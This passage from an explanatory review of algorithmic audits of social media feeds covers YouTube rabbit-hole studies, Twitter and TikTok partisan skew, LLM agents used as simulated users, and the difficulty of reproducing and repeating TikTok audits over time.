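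Only 6.1% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 15.4% watched one from an "alternative" channel, a category close to what other researchers call anti-woke. An estimated 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Subscribers to at least one extremist channel made up 84.7% of the views of extremist videos, and about half of all such views followed a visit to another website.

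Chen and colleagues also counted "rabbit holes", using four conditions that each narrow the previous one:

| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It took them to a more extreme kind of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
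| They did not subscribe to any channel of that kind | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The same data support the auditors' main finding. When participants watched an extremist video, 41.1% of the recommendations beside it were for other extremist videos, so an auditor whose puppets watched extremist channels would correctly have recorded many such recommendations. But extremist videos made up only 0.51% of viewing. If every video page shows the same number of recommendations, recommendations from one extremist video to another were about 0.2% of all recommendations (0.0051 × 0.411). The two percentages differ by a factor of about 200 because the first covers only recommendations beside extremist videos, while the second covers recommendations beside every video participants watched.

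### The auditors' reply

Rare exposure can still affect many people, so an average close to zero does not show that nobody was harmed. Hosseinmardi and colleagues put YouTube's American audience at more than 250 million. If 3% of them had the experience that Chen and colleagues counted as a rabbit hole, that would be about 7.5 million people in roughly five months. Many of them may have watched a single video and soon forgotten it, so this is not an estimate of how many people YouTube radicalised.

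Chen and colleagues make a similar point and describe their figures as a lower bound. Their strictest condition excludes everyone who already subscribed to a channel of the same kind, including people who first found such channels through a recommendation. YouTube may also have introduced some participants to extremist content before its 2019 changes.

Evidence that a platform can harm users can be a finding in itself. If an account with a stated age of 13 likes a few videos and the platform then fills its feed with self-harm videos, the company has a problem to fix, whether a thousand or a million children behave that way. The number of children affects how urgent the problem is, but the company can find that number much more easily than an outsider can. This argument supports claims about safeguards, but not claims that a platform is radicalising the public.

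Studies of real users have their own biases. Chen and colleagues' participants were the 1,181 people, out of 4,000 surveyed, who used a suitable browser and agreed to let researchers record their browsing. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble the American public, but weighting cannot correct for people with extreme views who refuse to take part. The heaviest viewers, at 0.6% of participants, would number only about seven without weighting, so one more or one fewer could change the findings about who watches extremist channels.

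Researchers studying real users also cannot change one factor, such as age, while keeping everything else fixed. Morosini and colleagues add that researchers cannot fully observe or control what participants saw and liked before a study began.

Real users' feeds sometimes confirm sock-puppet findings. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* analyses the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 American Twitter users, collected at the same time in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the algorithm than left-leaning ones, whether the participant was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. Sock puppets on Twitter had also shown a rightward tilt a few months earlier.

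The real feeds also helped explain the tilt, which disappeared when the researchers accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether the account was verified, and whether Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, had replied to or shared its posts. In a subset with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning participants, Musk's own account appeared in 94 of 376 chronological feeds and 179 of 376 algorithmic ones.

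Critics can also argue that a tilt in the puppets' feeds merely reflects what most users like. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* checks this by comparing the Republican skew in its bots' feeds with a prediction of what the bots would have received if TikTok had recommended videos purely by measures such as views, likes and followers. The check is useful but incomplete, because a video's views and likes partly depend on how often TikTok has already recommended it.

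### Whether language-model agents solve the problem

Language-model agents don't have to accept every recommendation, so they avoid the most obvious fault of the YouTube puppets. How well they show what real users see depends on how closely their choices match those of the people they represent.

Agents match people best on broad measures. *UXAgent* (2025) cites a study by Park and colleagues that simulated the survey answers of 1,052 people with a reported accuracy of 85%. *MOSAIC* (2025) created an agent for each of 204 participants and showed people and agents the same 30 posts. The people gave about two more likes per post and the agents wrote about two more comments, but neither difference was statistically significant.

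In an audit of personalisation, matching totals are weak evidence that agents behave like the users they imitate. Suppose half of a group likes only football posts and the other half likes only cooking posts. If every agent has the opposite preference from its user, the totals will still match. But a recommender responds to each account's choices, so every agent would receive the wrong feed.

Agents do much worse at predicting individual actions. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) gave models a real customer's online shopping session and asked them to predict the next action. DeepSeek-R1 predicted the exact action 11.86% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 did so 11.69% of the time. The test was strict, because models had to name the exact product clicked or the exact words of a search. They also had less information than the customer did. Training on real sessions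 improved the predictions, and both models are now old.

Simulated users tend to be easier to deal with in conversation than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares the two in customer-service tasks. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 15.3% of real people's. The simulated users also gave all the relevant information at the start and never showed real frustration. The AI agents serving them succeeded in up to 77.8% of tasks, compared with 63.6% with real people. A chatbot audit that uses such simulated users could therefore miss failures that occur when someone is vague or impatient.

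The persona may also have less influence than its author intends. Li, Han and Zhang (2026) found in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, descriptions of the agents' personas did not help to predict what they engaged with. Those agents were not trying to imitate particular people, so the finding may not apply to sock puppets that are. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) adds that simulated engagement may reflect the chosen model's biases, such as a known bias towards longer text. An auditor could mistake that bias for a platform's tendency to promote long posts.

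An agent can be useful without predicting every click, as long as its choices lead to a feed similar to the one the person's own choices would have produced. If a person would have watched one pasta video and the agent picks another, the platform may well recommend the same things next. Auditors could test how similar the feeds are by extending Hosseinmardi and colleagues' design. After several accounts have replayed the same person's history, two would keep following that person's actual choices, and the agent would choose for a third. If the agent's feed differs from the other two no more than they differ from each other, the agent is realistic enough for that measurement.

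Even an agent that passed would represent only one person. To estimate exposure across a platform, auditors would still need to know how common each kind of user is.

### Combining puppets with real users

In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) compared puppets directly with real Twitter users. They wanted to know whether Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions lead people into political echo chambers. As in their study of partisan skew, each of the 20 puppets began by following one Senate candidate in the 2022 midterm elections. Half then added only accounts that Twitter suggested, and the other half added accounts that their existing contacts had retweeted.

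For comparison, the researchers sampled 928 real followers of the same candidates. They let each puppet's follow list grow to the median length for the real followers of its candidate, and then measured the share of followed accounts that leaned towards the candidate's party:

| How the list grew | Republican candidates | Democratic candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's suggestions only | 19.6% | 40.5% |
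| Real followers | 42.5% | 46.7% |
| Accounts that contacts retweeted | 78.9% | 51.2% |

On average, the real users fell between the two kinds of puppet. An auditor who used only puppets could have concluded either that Twitter's suggestions broke up echo chambers or that Republican users lived in one where four in five accounts agreed with them.

Duskin and colleagues report that the real users also fell between the two groups of puppets in potential exposure to misleading election claims, but this is true only for followers of Republicans. Their contacts posted such claims in 0.62% of tweets, compared with 0.21% and 0.74% for the two groups of puppets. For followers of Democrats, the real figure was 0.11%, higher than for either group (0.076% and 0.065%). Real behaviour can therefore lie outside the range that two simple rules produce.

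The comparison does not show how much of a real user's follow list came from Twitter's suggestions. Real followers built their lists in many ways, and people follow politicians for reasons other than support. Each puppet started with a single contact, and each group had only about five puppets, so one unusual early choice could have affected the averages.

Researchers could also combine replayed histories with the controlled changes that Morosini and colleagues made on X. For example, two accounts could replay the same real person's viewing, one with a stated age of 25 and the other with a stated age of 55. Their behaviour would be realistic and identical, so a consistent difference in what the platform offered would come from the stated age. But a replay is fixed in advance, so this design would miss any effect that builds up as a person responds to a changed feed.

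To learn how a feed affects people, researchers have to change what real people see. *Auditing the audits* describes a Facebook experiment in which Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to switch some users to a chronological feed. Those users spent less time on the platform and saw more political content. Without a company's help, researchers can use browser extensions to alter the feed on a participant's own screen. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can also build and run their own recommendation systems on open networks such as Bluesky and test them on users there.

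An audit can supply the feeds to test in such experiments. If a platform recommends mostly videos from their own side to partisan puppets, researchers can show that mixture to some volunteers and a balanced one to others. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes a similar experiment with real YouTube videos. After each video, participants chose the next from four options. For one group, three of the four came from the same political side as the last video, and for the other group, the options were split evenly between the sides. The slanted recommendations had only limited effects on polarisation. But each participant watched at most five videos in one session, so the experiment could not detect a change in tastes that takes months.

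## Whether findings can be repeated and how long they last

An audit describes a platform only during the weeks when the accounts were running. If a regulator later orders TikTok to change its feed, someone has to repeat the audit to find out whether the company complied. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues tested whether this is feasible by trying to repeat earlier studies of which user actions shape a TikTok feed. They conclude that such audits are hard to reproduce and that their findings often hold only briefly. They have strong evidence for the first conclusion but much weaker evidence for the second.

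### What the earlier studies found

In summer 2021, Boeker and Urman ran pairs of accounts on TikTok's website. One account in each pair liked posts, followed creators or watched some videos for longer, while the other only scrolled. They fitted a trend line to the difference between the two feeds over about 20 sessions. The average slope was 1.59% when one account followed creators, 0.98% when it watched some videos for longer and 0.92% when it liked posts, compared with 0.59% when neither did any of these. Following had the strongest effect. Liking and watching for longer had such similar effects that the paper's abstract and conclusion rank them in opposite orders.

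Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, also found that following and liking mattered most, but their evidence came mainly from the records of 220 real users. They ran only five bots, as a baseline. They counted a video as personalised if it was linked to the user's earlier behaviour, for example if it shared a hashtag with a video the user had liked among the last 50. After subtracting the matches expected by chance, they estimated that TikTok personalised 30–50% of each user's first 1,000 videos.

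They then compared users with the most and least personalised feeds. The first group had liked 14% of their videos and watched 93% of each video on average, compared with 3% and 84% for the second group. This comparison is partly circular because the more videos someone likes, the more likely later videos are to share a hashtag with a liked one and count as personalised, even if likes don't affect what TikTok recommends. The similar results therefore support Boeker and Urman's ranking less than they appear to.

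### The 2025 experiment

Mosnar and colleagues ran 17 scenarios in January and February 2025, each with a tested account and a control account. Both accounts watched 250 videos in each of four sessions about a day apart. One scenario measured noise, four changed the tested account's location, seven changed how long it watched certain videos, three had it like videos and two had it follow creators. The researchers ran four of the scenarios twice with new accounts.

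The work took about nine person-months over five months, and the result was not an exact copy of the 2021 experiment:

| | Boeker and Urman | Mosnar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per account | About 20 | 4 |
| Videos per session | About 90 or 150 | 250 |
| Following | One creator every second session | 5 or 10 creators every session |
| Pairs used to test following | 5 | 2 |
| Main measures | Shared posts, hashtags, creators and sounds | Popularity of videos, similarity of hashtags |

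Said (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, found that researchers who set out to reproduce recommender experiments often extend them instead of strictly repeating them. Extensions can be useful, but they make a different result harder to interpret.

Mosnar and colleagues got a different result. They concluded that watching affected the feed most and following second, while liking helped only when the account liked videos on set interests. Watching a video twice had slightly more effect than watching it once, and watching it four times had a strong effect. Boeker and Urman had also concluded that the longer an account watched, the more its feed changed, although Mosnar and colleagues present the effect of longer watching as different from what earlier studies found.

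TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the study and 15 more after it. With 17 scenarios and four repeats, the design implies 42 accounts, so TikTok banned almost half. The later bans could not interrupt data collection, but TikTok may have suspected those accounts earlier. In Italy, TikTok banned accounts so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit there.

### Likes and follows that TikTok may not have recorded

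After the experiment, Mosnar and colleagues used the European Union's data-protection law to request TikTok's records of the accounts. The watch histories matched the researchers' own logs almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts.

The researchers found the same gap for ordinary accounts used only through the website, so bot detection alone does not explain it. Likes and follows made in the phone app, however, appeared as expected.

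The missing records undermine the comparison between actions. In the liking scenarios, the tested account and its control watched every video in full and differed only in the likes. If TikTok's recommender never received the likes, the tested account was in effect a second control, and the experiment compared watching, which TikTok registered, with likes that had no effect. Mosnar and colleagues acknowledge that the missing records may have biased their results.

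It also suggests another explanation for the change since 2021. Boeker and Urman used the website too, and found that following had a strong effect. TikTok may since have changed how the website handles follows without changing how much weight its recommender gives them. A person who follows creators in the app might see no difference.

The records are not conclusive, because TikTok could use a like without including it in the data it gives the user. A better test would repeat the liking and following scenarios in the app, where TikTok does record likes and follows. Auditors can also check for missing records before the main study by having a pilot account like ten videos and follow ten creators, then requesting its data.

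The same uncertainty affects other audits that use TikTok's website. KInIT, where Mosnar and colleagues work, ran its later audits of polarising topics and advertising to minors in a browser, according to KInIT's *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026). The accounts in these audits also watched relevant videos to the end, so their feeds could adapt even if the likes never registered. A real user who likes videos in the app might still have seen a stronger effect.

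### How the measure changes the answer

Mosnar and colleagues used several measures of personalisation, and these disagree about which action matters most. One measure is the popularity of the recommended videos. As TikTok learns an account's interests, it should recommend more niche videos with fewer views, so popularity should fall faster for the tested account than for its control. The table compares the first 125 videos with the last 125:

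| What the tested account did | Change in views, control | Change in views, tested account |
|---|---|---|
| Liked random videos or followed random creators | −18% | −67% |
| Liked videos matching set interests or creators | −66% | −64% |
| Watched random videos for longer | −38% | −2% |
| Watched videos matching set interests for longer | −64% | −70% |

By this measure, random likes and follows had the largest effect, and watching random videos for longer seemed to make a feed less personalised. If TikTok did not register most likes and follows, the 49-point gap in the first row is mostly noise, and smaller gaps are weak evidence of an effect.

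The researchers based their conclusion about watching on hashtags instead. The feeds of the tested and control accounts became 2.06 percentage points less similar when the tested account watched random videos for longer, and 1.35 points less similar when it chose videos by interest. When it liked videos at random, the feeds became 9.06 points more similar. Mosnar and colleagues interpret this as TikTok exploring the account's tastes, but it could also be chance. Because the measure can move nine points in an unexpected direction, it is weak evidence for an effect of one or two points.

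A third measure, the share of videos with hashtags matching the account's interests, was higher for watching at first and for liking later. The switch came after about 1,000 videos, but the study ran for only four sessions of 250 videos. It could therefore observe little of what happened next, and the late rise needs a longer test.

The results also depend on how strictly hashtags are compared. Under the strict version, a video tagged #cat, #pets and #funny has nothing in common with one tagged #cutecat and #kitten. Under the looser version, the two count as completely similar because "cutecat" contains "cat". The looser version can catch related videos that the strict one misses, but it would also match #cat with #education, which also contains "cat".

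In the location tests, the strict measure showed 25–38% similarity between control accounts, all in the United States, and about a tenth of that for most comparisons involving accounts in other countries. The looser measure showed 80–90% similarity between the American accounts and about 65% for most of the other comparisons. Location affected the feed by both measures, but an auditor could describe the effect as overwhelming using the strict measure or moderate using the looser one.

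Mosnar and colleagues report that the similarity of identical accounts' feeds fell from 35% in 2021 to about 10% in 2025. The fall may partly come from how they measured similarity. They switched from counting identical posts to comparing hashtags, and they averaged over every possible pair of videos, which produces low numbers even for identical feeds. Suppose two accounts receive the same ten videos, each with one hashtag that none of the others has. The feeds overlap completely, but only 10 of the 100 possible pairs match, so the average similarity is 10%. In the actual data, videos within a single account's feed were only about 20% similar to one another.

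### What could have changed

Some obstacles to repeating the earlier studies came from the researchers rather than TikTok. The code that Boeker and Urman released lacked a description of its database, which Mosnar and colleagues had to reconstruct. The link to Vombatkere and colleagues' code did not work. The papers also left out details such as how long an account should watch a video, and sometimes did not match the code. Because of these gaps, the new team had to guess at parts of the procedure.

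TikTok's pages had also changed. About one item in 20 was now a livestream and one in four was an advertisement, far more than in the earlier studies. The page structure differed between countries and changed several times during the 2025 experiment. KInIT's *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok* gives the example of an audit program that looks for a button labelled "Allow All" and gets stuck when TikTok changes the label to "Accept".

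The videos available to recommend were different too. Boeker and Urman gave one account an interest in the hashtag #euro2020, for the football championship held in summer 2021. TikTok was unlikely to recommend those videos in 2025, so Mosnar and colleagues used a more current list of interests. They would have needed new hashtags even if the original program had still worked.

TikTok may also have changed its recommendation algorithm between the two experiments, but the content, the website and the researchers' procedure could have changed too. Comparing the two results cannot show how much each change contributed to the difference. Changes could even cancel out, so getting the same result again does not prove that the algorithm stayed the same.

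| Possible cause | Evidence that would help to identify it |
|---|---|
| A different measure | Old data recalculated with the new measure |
| A different procedure | Old and new procedures run at the same time |
| Different available content | Archived items and control accounts from both periods |
| A changed website | Screenshots, the platform's records of the accounts, and a comparison with the app |
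| A changed algorithm | A difference that remains after the other checks |

The comparison also cannot show how long a finding lasts. Mosnar and colleagues found no significant differences when they repeated four scenarios within two months. Their only other comparison spans about three and a half years, so they have no evidence for the time in between. Some broad findings still held after the longer gap, including the effects of location and longer watching. The ranking of actions did not hold, but it may have depended on the method from the start.

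### Archives and parallel baselines

An archive of what the accounts saw would let researchers apply a new measure to old data. If Mosnar and colleagues had calculated their hashtag similarity from the 2021 feeds, they would have had two comparable numbers. Researchers could also relabel the old videos with a newer language model and check whether a topic had become rarer. An archive needs the text, transcripts and images as well as the web addresses, because videos disappear, especially political ones, as Bekavac and Mayer found.

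Researchers cannot recreate an old version of a platform, even with a complete archive. For example, they cannot run TikTok's current recommender on the 2021 videos, because TikTok decides which videos are available.

Control accounts that run alongside the tested accounts can help to separate changes in personalisation from changes in content. Take these invented results for an account interested in gaming:

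| | Gaming account | Control account | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 40% gaming videos | 12% | 28 points |
| Second audit | 30% gaming videos | 4% | 26 points |

The gaming account's share of gaming videos fell by ten points, but the control account's fell by eight, probably because TikTok was showing fewer gaming videos to everyone. Personalisation, measured as the difference between the two accounts, therefore weakened by only two points.

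This calculation assumes that a general decline in gaming videos lowers both accounts' shares by the same number of percentage points. If the decline instead lowers both shares by the same proportion, a ratio is the better measure, and it leads to a different conclusion. The gaming account received 3.3 times as many gaming videos as the control in the first audit and 7.5 times as many in the second, which suggests that personalisation became stronger. Auditors should therefore choose the measure before they see the second set of results.

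By running the old procedure alongside the new one, researchers could measure the effect of their own changes. Suppose the new procedure had found a difference of 15 points in the second audit, while the old one found the 26 points in the table. The two published results (28 and 15) would then differ by 13 points, 11 from the change in procedure and two from changes on the platform. Mosnar and colleagues could not have copied everything from 2021, but they could have had one pair of accounts follow a single creator every second session, as before.

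Kaplan and colleagues' cloned accounts provide an especially close parallel baseline within one audit, but researchers cannot save a clone and compare it with a new account years later.

### Sharing code and repeating audits

Mosnar and colleagues released their code, data and analysis, so other researchers can check the calculations and see exactly what each account did. Releasing these materials takes less work than reconstructing a missing procedure, and researchers have little excuse for withholding them unless the data would expose private information.

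Sharing code only partly helps others repeat an audit, because a program written for today's website may not run next year. The recorded data will probably be useful for longer. For the audit of polarising topics, KInIT published a dataset designed to include each video's description and transcript, the language model's classification, and the time of every watch, like, bookmark and skip. Someone who distrusts the model's classifications can replace them without running a new account.

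Mosnar and colleagues also recommend continuous audits. If researchers repeated the same procedure every month, they could see roughly when a result changed and compare that date with a redesign, an election or a new law. They would also be less likely to mistake a temporary change for a lasting one. In their 2021 experiment, Boeker and Urman saw the difference between paired feeds drop regularly around weekends. They attributed the drops to software updates and smoothed them out, but they had no direct evidence of updates. Changes in what people post or watch at weekends could also have caused the drops.

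Chatbots may need even more frequent checks, since GPT-5's behaviour in conversations about delusions reversed within two months under the same API name.

Repeating an audit on several platforms can help show whether a change is specific to one of them. If political videos become more common on TikTok and YouTube in the same week, an election may explain both increases. If they increase only on TikTok, a change specific to TikTok is more likely, though it could be in the content, the website or the algorithm.

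Some questions can be studied repeatedly across platforms. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) covers the second wave of a study of misinformation on six platforms in four EU countries. For each platform and country, fact-checkers examined a sample of 500 posts in which widely viewed posts were more likely to be included. The study did not use sock puppets and does not measure how a feed adapts to a user. The second wave added two indicators, on AI-generated misinformation and audience growth, which have no earlier results for comparison.

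Continuous audits have to update their topics while keeping results comparable over time. Researchers would learn little about TikTok in 2026 from an account that still searched for Euro 2020, but replacing its interests could change the results even if the platform had not changed. They could run the old and new topic lists together for one wave and measure the difference.

### Model-based auditing

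Srba, Pecher and colleagues (2025), in *Model-based Algorithmic Auditing of Social Media AI Algorithms*, propose making repeated audits cheaper by building a simplified model of social media users, content and behaviour, then using it to design audits that are not tied to one website. The model would describe users rather than reproduce TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

In KInIT's *Audit scenario co-creation methods* (2026), an auditor first writes an abstract scenario, which might specify 100 users, their ages and interests, and an instruction to "up-vote" matching videos. A separate step turns this into accounts, search terms and clicks on a particular platform. If TikTok moves its like button, researchers can update the click without changing the scenario. They can also use the same scenario on YouTube Shorts.

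When a platform changes its pages, an audit's automated instructions can stop working. KInIT's software takes a screenshot every second and monitors the page for obstacles, so researchers can find out when this happened. But a click on the right button does not prove that the platform registered the like. The institute calls its methods "first prototypes". They work on TikTok and YouTube Shorts, and people still have to help create the accounts.

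The model of users is less developed. KInIT's *Social media model and user interaction prediction methods* (2026) reports that TikTok twice rejected the institute's applications to use its research API. After appeals, TikTok offered a restricted environment that didn't have enough data for the project, so the researchers took many of their figures from marketing blogs. Their example file for TikTok includes an average of 12 sessions a day and 21 seconds per video.

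The program draws a user's age group, gender and region from separate distributions. Region determines the user's favourite topics and average time on TikTok, while age determines how often the user interacts with videos. Two users of the same age from the same region therefore differ in behaviour only by chance. The model cannot represent, for example, people who follow politics closely and also scroll more than their neighbours.

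For now, model-based auditing looks more useful for keeping a procedure consistent than for making the accounts representative. Better data, which KInIT hopes to obtain through the Digital Services Act, could change this. The software lets researchers update the figures without rewriting the program, but they would need to save each version because an update could change the simulated users' behaviour and therefore their feeds.

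The language models that guide the accounts and label the videos can change too. KInIT used GPT-4.1, which runs on a company's servers, to choose which videos its accounts watched. It identified advertisements with a small version of Qwen3-VL, whose weights researchers can download and keep. If a hosted model becomes unavailable, auditors can label the archived videos again with its replacement, but they cannot find out which videos the replacement would have chosen to watch at the time.
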